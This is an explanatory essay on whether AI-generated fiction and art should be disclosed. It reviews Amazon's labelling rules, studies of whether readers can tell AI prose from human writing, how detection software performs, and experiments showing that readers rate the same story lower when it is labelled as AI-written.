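# Should AI-made art be disclosed when no one can tell it from human work?

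## The question and the distinctions it needs

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or sound in response to written requests. People now use them to make novels, songs and illustrations that audiences often cannot tell from human work. Publishers, online shops and legislatures therefore have to decide whether the maker or seller of such a work must disclose the model's part in it. This question differs from the one raised by deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or photographs that mislead people about real events. A short story doesn't claim to report real events, so the only false belief a reader is likely to take from it is about who or what made it.

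Suppose a reader enjoys a short story and learns a week later that a model wrote it. The words are the same, but her belief about where they came from has changed. She had perhaps supposed that somebody remembered a kitchen like the one in the story, or threw away a worse ending, and nobody did. The novelist Lionel Shriver asks whether that matters, so long as readers still find the result entertaining. Michel (2026), in *Of Course It’s Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art*, replies that people revise such judgements all the time, as when they learn that an athlete cheated, that a dish contains something other than the menu stated, or that a garment's label gives the wrong material. The food and clothing examples differ from the story because a wrong ingredient can make a diner ill and cheap cloth wears out. Michel's comparison of a handcrafted sculpture with a 3D-printed one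 is closer, because the two could look identical.

Arguments about disclosure tend to run three questions together: whether a reader can tell that a model wrote a story, whether she cares, and whether the author or the bookshop owed her that information. Experiments can answer the first fairly directly and the second with more difficulty. The third is a question of ethics and law that experiments alone can't answer.

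People can care whether AI made an image even when they can't tell by looking. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (Noti-Victor, 2025) gives the example of Marvel's *Secret Invasion*. Most viewers gave little thought to its opening credits in June 2023 until the series' director said that AI had generated the images. Protest followed at once, with some critics objecting on behalf of artists' jobs and others calling the images lazy. But caring does not by itself create a duty to disclose. Many people would like to know whether a celebrity wrote her own memoir, yet American law gives them no claim against a publisher who keeps quiet about a ghostwriter. Noti-Victor thinks hidden AI authorship is worse than hidden ghostwriting, but accepts that the law need not respect a preference merely because consumers have it. The paper therefore argues separately that the preference for knowing about AI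 authorship deserves respect.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted work

Three imaginary novelists show how much AI's role in a novel can vary. Anna writes her novel alone, then has a model correct the spelling and flag repeated words. Ben asks a model for a complete draft and spends months rewriting it. Carla gives a model a paragraph describing a plot and publishes its output as is.

Anna's novel is AI-assisted, meaning that the expression is a person's own and AI helped with tasks such as research, outlining or proofreading. Carla's is AI-generated because a model produced the words. Ben's is too, because the term covers work whose words, images or sounds came from a model, even if a person chose or edited them. Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, classifies the three novels the same way. Under Amazon's *Content Guidelines*, text that an AI tool created remains AI-generated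 "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", and Ben and Carla must declare it, while Anna doesn't have to declare her use of AI.

Ben can fairly complain that the rule puts him in the same category as Carla even though, if he has replaced nearly every sentence, very little of the model's prose is left. Other rules might treat him more favorably. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) grades books by the share of their text that software detects as AI: none, light (up to 25%) or substantial (above 25%). Thorough rewriting could move Ben's novel down a grade or two on that scale. American copyright protection depends on what the human contributed. According to Noti-Victor's *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI*, purely AI-generated content gets no protection, while a work made with AI assistance may get protection for the author's own contribution or arrangement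 of the generated parts. Ben might then hold copyright in his revisions but not in the sentences he left alone.

The order of work creates another difficulty. Suppose Dana writes her own draft and has a model improve every paragraph. Amazon treats using AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" a person's own text as assistance, so Dana declares nothing, even though the model may have written many of the sentences in her book. Her book and Ben's could contain the same mixture of human and machine prose, yet only Ben would have to declare AI use. If the test is who produced the words, such heavy rewriting makes Dana's book AI-generated too.

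Distinguishing works only by who wrote the words can also miss things a reader might care about. If an author takes a plot from a model and writes every sentence herself, the novel is AI-assisted, and a reader who values invention above style may feel that the AI did the more important part. *StoryScope* (2026), a study that compares the narrative choices in human and AI stories, suggests that originality is coming to depend more on how a story is conceived than on how it is written.

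### What it means to be indistinguishable

In a typical test, researchers show people a set of works, half of them human and half AI-generated, and ask who made each one. Human and AI work are indistinguishable, for a stated audience, length and medium, when people's guesses are no more accurate than the 50% expected from random guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy at spotting AI-written self-descriptions was between 50% and 52%.

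Whether 52% counts as chance depends on the number of guesses. Someone guessing at random 100 times will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so 52 correct answers are no evidence of skill. With 10,000 guesses, the usual range shrinks to between 49% and 51%, and a score of 52% would point to a real but nearly useless ability, which adds one correct answer in every fifty guesses. Scores can also fall below chance, as in a poetry study cited by Dibia in which readers were right 46.6% of the time. If a score is reliably under 50%, readers are noticing some difference and attributing it to the wrong maker.

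A claim that no one can tell AI-made art from human work should state the audience, the length of the work and the medium. Audience matters because an average can hide readers who can tell. If one reader in ten could always tell and the other nine guessed, the group would score 55%, and a careless summary would report that people can barely do it. Readers do differ in this ability. Dibia notes that annotators who use language models every day for writing identify AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Length matters because a favourite metaphor or a habit of plotting may show only over several chapters. Medium matters because failure with poems is no evidence of failure with songs.

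Tests of this sort usually also leave out the context of a work, which a customer can see. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that in 4.4% of them the reviewer suspected AI authorship. Some reviewers pointed to the prose, while others cited authors who seemed not to exist, machine-made pictures, or chatbot replies left in the text. The study did not check whether these suspicions were correct. But a person who fails to identify AI writing from the text alone can still notice from the author's biography that something is wrong.

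*The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) reports that in an internal test on English text, the detection company Pangram found that its software missed 0.37% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.0090% of human ones, or about 9 in 100,000. This is far more accurate than ordinary readers, but accuracy also depends on how the text was produced. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), an earlier test with Pangram missed 97% of excerpts from models that had received extra training on a particular author's books. *StoryScope* found that a program could still separate human from AI stories by their narrative choices after the researchers had set surface style aside. A program can thus sometimes identify an AI novel when its buyers can't, which affects whether anyone could enforce a disclosure rule.

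### Blind, informed and process preferences

People can prefer one work to another without being able to tell who made either. Someone might pick the same one of two unmarked colas nine times in ten without knowing which company makes it. Similarly, the poetry readers who misidentified the AI poems also rated them higher for rhythm and beauty, which they could not have done consistently unless they had perceived some difference. The two findings are easy to confuse. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* mentions writing students who preferred AI imitations of well-known authors or could not tell the difference, but only the preference is evidence of what the students enjoyed.

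A choice between two mugs shows the kinds of preference involved. The mugs have the same glaze, weight and shape, but one was thrown by hand and the other was moulded in a factory. A shopper's blind preference is the mug she chooses, or rates higher, when nobody has told her which is which. Her informed preference is the one she chooses when she knows. If she wants the hand-thrown mug because a potter threw it, she has a process preference, which is a preference about how something was made, apart from how it looks, reads or sounds.

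The idea comes from consumer law. Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, applied it to facts about production that may not show in the product, such as working conditions, harm to animals or the environment, and genetic modification. American shoppers who once looked for the union label had such preferences. Regulators and trade lawyers have often dismissed them because they think only facts about the product itself are a proper basis for distinguishing goods. Kysar thinks this distinction is too weak to justify dismissing these preferences, given how many different reasons people have for caring about production.

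The reasons vary for handmade goods. In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer found across four studies that describing a product as handmade made it more attractive, largely because people felt that such products symbolically "contain love". The economist Thorstein Veblen emphasized status. In his example, retold in the Driehaus Museum's *Thorstein Veblen and the ‘Theory of the Leisure Class’*, a hand-wrought silver spoon and a machine-made one of base metal serve soup equally well, but the costly spoon pleases partly because its price confers status. (The spoons also differ in metal, so they are a less clean comparison than the mugs.) Shoppers in a hurry, however, had little use for details of how a product was crafted, according to research reported by the Australian university QUT (2025). For art, Noti-Victor distinguishes ethical concern for the workers whom AI may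 replace, an aesthetic attachment to authenticity, and fans' loyalty to a particular artist.

A gap between blind and informed preference does not prove that people have a process preference. The shopper may expect the hand-thrown mug to last longer, which is a belief about the product. Someone choosing a novel may likewise expect one labelled "AI-generated" to have dull prose. The reader who has already finished and enjoyed her story no longer has to guess its quality. If her opinion of it drops when she learns that AI wrote it, either she cared about its origin or the news made her doubt her own taste, and the two are hard to separate in an experiment. At a minimum, the experimenter must vary the story and the label independently. *Bot or not* did this by giving people a human or an AI story and telling them, truly or falsely, which it was. They rated the AI story higher, and they rated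 either story higher when they believed that a person had written it.

Sales figures are a poor guide to process preferences in a market without labels. A buyer who would pay more for a novel written by a human cannot act on that preference if no cover mentions AI, so her purchases look the same as those of a buyer who does not care. Kysar concludes that lawmakers cannot choose the rules simply by looking at what people buy, because purchases depend partly on what the rules allow buyers to know.

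### Forms of disclosure

Disclosure can take several forms, and they differ a good deal in who ends up with the information.

- A public label appears on the work or beside it, where the audience can read it. An advertisement for the brand Guess in the August 2025 issue of *Vogue* carried one: an essay on the technology site Stuff describes a notice in small print that the model in the picture was AI-generated. A label of this kind helps only those who notice it.
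- A private declaration goes from the maker to a platform. Cader (2023), in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*, reported the introduction of Amazon's rule in September 2023. Authors must inform Amazon, and the guidelines do not promise to pass the information on. According to the software vendor Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, buyers never see it on the product page.
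- Machine-readable data sits inside the file and records which tools made or altered it. A shop or a viewing program can detect the record and display a notice, but a person who merely looks at the picture learns nothing, and a passage retyped from a book carries no such data with it.
- A human-made mark is a voluntary statement that a person made the work. Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* gives as examples the "Books by People" label for publishers and the "AI-free" notices that some film-makers put in their opening credits.

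A human-made mark shifts the burden of proof to people who don't use AI. A novelist who used no AI has nothing to do under a rule that AI-generated work must be labelled, but to get a human-made mark she has to apply, and perhaps keep drafts and notes as evidence. Leiden Law Blog points out that current copyright rules are built around finished works, and that proving a work human would require an audit of the creative process and fixed rules about what human creativity is. Buyers can also infer that an unlabelled book is human-made if AI labels are compulsory and sellers obey, but where only voluntary human-made marks exist, an unmarked book could be AI-generated or written by a novelist who never heard of the scheme.

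Two policy positions dominate the debate. Supporters of a disclosure duty want the law or platforms to require makers and sellers to disclose any use of AI, because buyers can't take it into account if sellers hide it. Supporters of a voluntary system say that human-made labels and ordinary rules against false claims are enough, because buyers who want human work will favor sellers who can vouch for it.

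## Blind tests of human and machine prose

The effect of a label depends partly on what people choose without one. If readers reliably picked human prose when nobody told them who wrote it, AI-generated novels would struggle with or without a disclosure rule. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested for such a preference in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They preregistered the study, meaning they filed their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which leaves less room for choosing a flattering analysis afterwards.

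### Fifty authors and their imitators

The researchers picked 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and asked both people and models to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in a particular author's voice. The people were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs. For each author, they received twenty sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the excerpt. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

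The researchers gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions as the writers. They also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model for each of 30 living authors by continuing its training on that author's complete books. They left the passage that everyone had to imitate out of the training text.

Readers then saw two unlabeled excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers did the same tasks online. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

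The study's results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose readers pick the AI excerpt in 58 of 100 comparisons. The odds of picking the AI excerpt are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the odds of picking the human excerpt are 42 to 58, or 0.72. Dividing 1.38 by 0.72 gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio below 1 means readers picked the human excerpt more often.

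To get back from a published ratio to a percentage, take its square root and divide that by itself plus one. The trained readers' ratio for the quality of fine-tuned models was 1.87. Its square root is 1.37, and 1.37 divided by 2.37 is 58%. (The more familiar conversion skips the square root and would give 65%. That is too high here, because the ratio compares the AI excerpt's odds with the human excerpt's odds and not with even odds.) Applied to all the results, the conversion gives these figures:

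| Model | Readers | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: share choosing AI | Style: odds ratio | Style: share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

Trained readers preferred human writing to the prose of models that had been given only a prompt. The paper describes this preference as six- to eight-fold, but those figures are odds ratios. In plain counts, the human excerpt won slightly less than three times for every AI win. General readers already leaned towards the AI on quality. Fine-tuning the models moved both groups further towards the AI, and it moved the trained readers more.

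The 58% for trained readers is the least certain of these results. It rests on 270 judgments, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. All the fine-tuned results also depend on thirty AI excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human ones. Before anyone judged these excerpts, the researchers regenerated any that left out required content or copied from the author's books, and had GPT-4o correct errors in grammar and logic.

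The human writers each followed someone else's outline and imitated someone else's voice, so their passages were not their own best work. Literary Hub describes students who preferred AI imitations of authors such as Junot Díaz to the authors themselves. In the published study, readers compared the AI's imitation of Díaz with a student's, and Díaz's own passage appeared only as a reference in the style task. The study therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a talented young writer at pastiche, but not that readers would choose the model over Díaz.

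The AI's excerpts won more than half of their quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon explains that the novelist Tony Tulathimutte was harder to imitate. Dhillon suggests that Tulathimutte's internet slang and sharp changes of tone are hard to copy without making them bland. This fits the data better than Dhillon's other suggestion, that Tulathimutte's small output gave the model too little to learn from, because the study found no link across authors between the amount of training text and readers' preference for the AI.

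### What training changes in a reader

The two groups differed in what they liked and in how much readers within each group agreed with one another. The study measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, kappa was 0.67 among trained readers and 0.12 among general readers.

A kappa of 0.12 implies that two general readers who saw the same pair chose the same excerpt about 63% of the time. If they had chosen independently, each with a 70% chance of picking the AI excerpt, they would still have matched 58% of the time. The general readers' large majority for AI therefore came from many people leaning the same way while disagreeing about particular passages. Two trained readers would have matched about 84% of the time, so their average of 58% combines contests they mostly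 agreed the AI had won with others they mostly agreed it had lost.

Low agreement might mean that the general readers weren't paying attention. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, a lax limit given that two 450-word passages take about four minutes to read. But they also required a written reason for each choice and checked that people hadn't used AI to write it. Random clicking cannot explain a figure of 70%, because it pulls results towards 50%. Skimming might, if smooth prose is easier to appreciate on a quick read than difficult prose.

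In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that lay judges mostly cited flow, organization and clarity when explaining their judgments, often remarking that a passage was easier to follow. Trained judges wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery or syntax served the meaning. According to Dhillon, the trained judges were put off by over-explained emotion, stock metaphors and a smoothness that felt unearned in the prompted models' work.

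When models were prompted but not fine-tuned, trained readers liked an excerpt less the more strongly detection software rated it as AI. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. Fine-tuning removed much of the link, and the clichés' contribution became too small to distinguish from zero. General readers had not penalized machine-sounding prose even before fine-tuning.

The trained readers' agreement about the prompted models is some evidence that they were responding to real features of the text, but it does not prove that they were right and the public wrong. They came from a small group of similar programs that teach similar standards, so they may have agreed because they shared a taste. For disclosure, the more important finding is that even these readers no longer preferred human writing once a model had learned an author's habits, and chose the model's work slightly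 more often than not.

### Detection and cost

The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Another program, GPTZero, identified 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither wrongly flagged a human excerpt. A publisher who ran such software on a suspect manuscript in 2025 could have caught a writer who simply prompted ChatGPT but missed one who had fine-tuned a model on a single novelist's work.

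Detection has improved since. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models, given a simple request, now identify AI prose about as well as Pangram's newer version. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They were less accurate on texts from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This matters because someone who wanted to imitate an author would do it by modifying a model, although such imitations would need to be tested separately.

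Fine-tuning was also cheap. Training the model and generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel, cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript that long. The $81 understates the cost of a publishable book, because somebody would still have to plan it and select and edit the text. Even so, a publisher could pay an editor for many weeks of this work before the total approached the writer's fee.

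### Two tests by novelists

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a public test in August 2025. *So ... is AI writing any good?* (Lawrence, 2025) presented eight stories of about 350 words, all on the theme of a demon. ChatGPT 5 wrote four of them, and Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote one each. Visitors voted on whether each story was AI and rated it from one to five stars.

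In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) reports that about 3,000 people voted on whether a human or an AI wrote the first of eight stories, and 1,129 rated the eighth. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, published the same month, gives a count of 964. The majority was right about three stories and wrong about three, and there was no clear majority on the other two. An AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories scored higher on average than the human ones.

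Large majorities of voters believed, correctly, that a person had written Lawrence's story and, wrongly, that AI had written Wurts's. Lawrence compares the voters to a coin toss, but coin tosses would have split both votes roughly in half. Voters evidently shared ideas about what AI prose sounds like, and Wurts's dense, archaic sentences matched them. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports a similar failure among readers in a published experiment.

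The voters were self-selected visitors to a fantasy author's blog, who were trusted not to look up the answers, and those who reached the eighth story were presumably keener than those who gave up. The other weakness is the small number of stories, which more voters would not have fixed. Thousands of votes are good evidence of how these eight stories compare but very weak evidence about AI and human fiction in general, because one unusually good or bad story can swing the average of four. Lawrence also warns that the novelists rarely write at this length and that AI does best at it. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* argues that the result reflects low standards among professional writers and a shortage of discerning readers.

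*AI writing results* (Lawrence, 2023), which covers an earlier round against ChatGPT 4, allows a rough comparison. Voters reached a clear majority on seven of the eight main pieces, and the majority was right about five. The drop from five correct verdicts to three may reflect better models, but the authors, stories and voters also changed, and many people in 2023 voted after Lawrence had published the answers.

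Vauhini Vara, a novelist and journalist, persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her books. She asked people who knew her writing to separate the model's passages from hers. Some of her passages came from a novel she had not yet published, she told Literary Hub. The novelist Karan Mahajan, a friend of decades who knew her writing well, could not tell her passages from the model's.

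This result is less damning than it sounds, since Vara deliberately included passages of her own that she thought might pass for AI. Still, it bears on the claim that people who love an author's work would know the real thing, because one devoted reader didn't. Blind tests with strangers cannot address that claim. In response, Vara resolved to revise the novel so that it sounded less like her earlier work. Mahajan could imagine preferring an AI-generated book in her style to a real one if its plot were better, and thought he might not care if she used AI for sections that didn't interest her.

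### Newer models and longer texts

The biggest test of 2026 was a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in *The New York Times* in March. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI, a result that Chakrabarty and his colleagues cite in support of their own. With that many readers, the preference is too large to be chance, but it is slight, and the passages were chosen oddly. According to *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the quiz's instructions, the AI first chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version. The blogger also thought that any reader of modern American poetry would recognize one of the human samples. If so, the test was not blind for those readers. FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages don't require a writer to stay coherent for long, and expects longer ones to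 favor people for now.

Few researchers have tested longer texts. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) used complete stories of 1,331 to 1,807 words. Volunteers at a public library in northern Italy read one by Alberto Moravia, from 1954, and two that GPT-4o had written in imitation of its plot and style. Moravia's story averaged 6.83 out of 10, and the AI stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42. Only 18 people rated all three, and their scores varied by about two points around each average, so gaps of half a point mean little. AI stories took 16 of the 22 first-place votes, counting ties, but they made up two of the three entries and would have taken about 15 if readers had no preference.

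Farrell's test has one advantage over the others because nobody told the readers that AI was involved. One reader, who taught French at a university and regularly checked students' work for unauthorized AI use, worked it out anyway. In earlier experiments with the same stories, Farrell had asked translators to identify the AI texts, and they noticed grammatical errors and English-sounding phrases. The library readers mentioned none of these. People who read for pleasure may overlook evidence they would find if they were looking for it.

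Human writing did better in the longest test, reported in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026). Keen readers of fiction compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word excerpts from books. Under close reading, they favored the human translation in 522 of 772 judgments, or 68%. Under immersive reading, they favored it in 19 of 30, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Automatic scoring methods, including language models used as judges, all scored the machine translations higher, so researchers can't use them in place of readers to judge long texts.

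A translation test leaves out much of what novelists do, because a human author has already supplied the plot and characters in both versions. It also differs from the short-passage tests in many ways besides length, so length may not explain why human work did better in it. None of these 2026 studies compares a novel by a current model with one by a person. In 2025 both Lawrence and Chakrabarty's team thought that models could not yet sustain a book unaided, and Dhillon said that research on longer prose was under way. Both judgments were about models that have since been replaced.

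### What a choice between passages measures

Short excerpts hide some differences between human and AI writing. In the study of 50 authors, the writers and the models all worked from a summary of what had to happen, so none of them had to invent a story. But *StoryScope* found a lasting difference in how humans and models invent stories. Human writers made rarer narrative choices, while the stories from five AI models clustered together. A person who reads only one AI story can't notice this, since a twist that seems fresh the first time can be tiresome by the tenth. Someone who bought AI novels for a year might therefore come to like them less than tests of single passages would predict.

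Blind tests also may not measure enjoyment. Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people want to prefer human writing, so when they compare two passages, they first guess which is human and then favor that one. On this account, people who choose the AI passage often do so because they think a person wrote it. Read's main evidence is the poetry experiment, in which readers apparently mistook the simpler AI poems for human work.

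If Read is right, supporters of disclosure could cite the AI's wins as cases of people failing to get what they wanted. The explanation fits the *Times* quiz and Lawrence's test, where everyone knew that AI had written some of the texts. It fits Farrell's library less well, because readers who don't suspect AI have no reason to guess who wrote a story, and the AI stories had no obvious disadvantage there. The general readers who praised clarity and flow might have been describing what they enjoyed or what they took for signs of a human author. An experimenter could find out which by giving the same passages to two groups and mentioning AI to only one of them.

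The same doubt applies to trained readers. The 27% would be the same whether they rejected the prompted models' excerpts because they disliked the clichés or because they recognized a chatbot's writing.

Choosing between passages is a small part of what readers do with books. They also finish or abandon them, recommend them to friends, and wait years for an author's next one. In the tests, paid participants only choose between excerpts of 450 words, without the author's name, which a following depends on. The results are therefore better evidence about a shopper who samples the first page of an unfamiliar novel than about one of Robin Hobb's regular readers.

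Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers who had served as judges. When these writers learned that they had preferred AI excerpts, many said they no longer trusted themselves to recognize good AI writing. Some began to doubt their standards, while others decided that the process and intention behind writing matter more than the quality of the result. The writers also wanted publishers and online platforms to require disclosure. They may have discovered that they care about how writing is made, which a blind test cannot measure. They may also have been defending their profession after it lost to AI, which people who hope to make a living by writing have reason to do whatever they value as readers.

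## The same story under two labels

A blind test withholds the information that a disclosure rule would supply. *Bot or not* gives an idea of how much that information changes readers' ratings. It varied the story and its label independently, so some labels were false.

### The true author and the stated author

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published the study in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In their main experiment, 1,682 participants each read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The Chinese newspaper 新京报 (2026), in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, describes ChatGPT's stories as versions of the human ones, so the model may not have had to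 invent much.

Participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). Believing that the author was human added about 3%. The table below converts the quality figures to an index, with the lowest-rated combination of author and label set to 100. The index values are estimates from the reported percentages, not the study's own averages, and they assume that the human label raised ratings of both kinds of story by the same proportion.

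| True author | Readers told "a person" | Readers told "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 103 | 100 |
| ChatGPT | 109 | 106 |

Comparing scores down a column shows the effect of the writing, and comparing them across a row shows the effect of the label. For readers who assume that every story is human, the left-hand column applies, and the AI stories lead by 109 to 103. With honest labels, the AI stories would get their right-hand score and the human stories would keep their left-hand one, so the AI stories would lead by 106 to 103. On these estimates, disclosure would halve the AI stories' lead.

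The publisher's summary, quoted by dpa, agrees with the table that AI stories people believed were written by humans scored highest. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) introduces the research as evidence that people are bad at telling the two apart and "might be pretty happy with bot-generated prose". That fairly describes the table's columns but omits the label's effect, which appears in the rows.

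The comparison between labels is also more dependable than the comparison between human and AI writing, because every story appeared under both labels. The comparison between human and AI writing used only three stories of each kind, so it has the same weakness as Lawrence's test. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 140 read each story under each label.

Sears and Weisberg then had 905 other people each read two stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and guess which one the human wrote. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. If the two groups were about equal in size, 52% is consistent with random guessing but 40% is well below it, so some readers probably noticed real differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them, as in the poetry study. People with more experience of AI did better, but familiarity with fiction didn't help.

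These guesses help to explain why false labels work in an experiment, since few readers could find anything in a story to contradict the label. Those who knew AI well may sometimes have doubted a false label, in which case the 3% slightly understates the effect of a label that everyone believes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that people with a favorable view of AI rated stories labelled as AI more highly than sceptics did.

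The main experiment can't show whether the human label raised ratings or the AI label lowered them, because every participant received one or the other. The term "disclosure penalty", which means the fall in ratings when the same work is said to be made by AI, describes only the gap between ratings under the two labels. The poetry study did have an unlabelled group, the one that preferred the AI poems. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*, the researchers told a second group that the poems were by humans and a third that they were by AI, and the human label brought higher ratings whether a human or AI had written the poems.

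### Better writing and the same penalty

If the penalty came only from the low quality of early AI writing, it should have faded as models improved. Three experiments offer a rough check. In May 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 American adults. The Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better* reports that the true author made no difference to how well people understood a story or how engaged they were, but that they enjoyed it more when they thought a person had written it. However, the human text was a poor example of human writing. The University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*, which appears to describe the same study, says the researchers made it by adding metaphor and imagery to ChatGPT's story, so both versions were AI-generated by the definitions used here.

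In 2024, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu gave people human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories and sometimes swapped the labels. The human versions were more engaging, and the AI label lowered ratings, as the University of Florida's headline, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, suggests. In the Villanova study two years later, the AI stories were more engaging.

The human and AI writing did equally well in the first study, the human writing did better in the second, and the AI writing did better in the third. In all three, stories did worse when they were labeled as AI-written. The three teams used different stories and measures, so the results don't form a clear trend, but they suggest that better AI prose won't remove the label's penalty by itself.

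### Choosing between labelled passages

The Villanova participants each rated one story, but shoppers usually compare books. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how labels affect comparisons. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took thirty of these exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same thirty styles. Each of 556 people then saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style.

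Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels the figure fell to 47.8%, and with the labels swapped it rose to 61.5%. Haverals and Martin report the gap between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points, as the bias. That gap measures how much labels can sway people, but a disclosure rule would only take readers from no labels to correct ones, a change of 7.5 points. As in the Villanova estimates, correct labels removed much of the AI's lead without giving human writing a clear one, since 47.8% is too close to an even split to count as a preference.

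The result is more surprising because the question was about style, not enjoyment, and whether a passage is in Cockney shouldn't depend on who wrote it. But the human label named Queneau and the AI label named GPT-4, so some people may have deferred to Queneau because he is a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found the same pattern, but only with AI models as the judges.

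Those models responded to labels much more strongly than people did. Thirteen of them chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. A publisher that used a model to sort manuscripts might therefore penalize authors more heavily for declaring AI use than human readers would, unless it hid the declaration from the model.

### Sixteen experiments on the penalty

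The largest body of evidence comes from Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 online experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, with final samples totaling 27,491 people. The *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* published the work, as Dolan (2026) reported in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the writing by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

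On a seven-point scale, a 6.2% fall would take a story's rating from 5.0 to about 4.7. That could happen if 31 of every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point, or if 10 lowered it by three points, and the rest didn't change theirs. These cases have about the same average, but the difference matters for disclosure because in the second case a few readers would have a strong use for a label while most would have none.

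In most of the experiments, the researchers attributed the human version to "a participant in a prior study". This makes the penalty more striking, because readers rated the same piece lower when it was credited to ChatGPT than when it was credited to an anonymous stranger with no literary reputation.

One experiment tested whether the penalty depends on the subject of a story. Readers might object to a program describing human life but mind less if it describes something no author has experienced. The researchers had ChatGPT write two stories, each in versions with human, animal or alien characters, and checked in advance that people found the versions about equally good. Each of 2,739 participants read one version, labeled as written by a human or by AI. The penalty was smaller for alien characters on ratings of creativity and enjoyment, but not reliably smaller on ratings of quality.

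This clue did not hold up in the next experiment, which had 3,510 participants, added robots and made the non-human characters less human-like. The advantage for alien stories disappeared, and the creativity penalty was, if anything, larger. The first experiment had compared the animal and alien versions with the human one on three ratings, six comparisons in all. If the six tests were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time. The enjoyment result was stronger than chance usually produces, but the larger experiment's failure to find the effect is a good reason not to build a theory on it.

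To address the objection that readers were simply marking down ChatGPT's poor prose, another experiment used five stories that had won the Writer's Digest short story competition between 2018 and 2022. The researchers told 1,572 participants that the author was an AI model, a participant in an earlier study, or a participant who had used an AI model. Labeling the stories as written by AI lowered their appeal by 0.393 on the rating scale, and labeling them as written by a person with AI help lowered it by 0.390.

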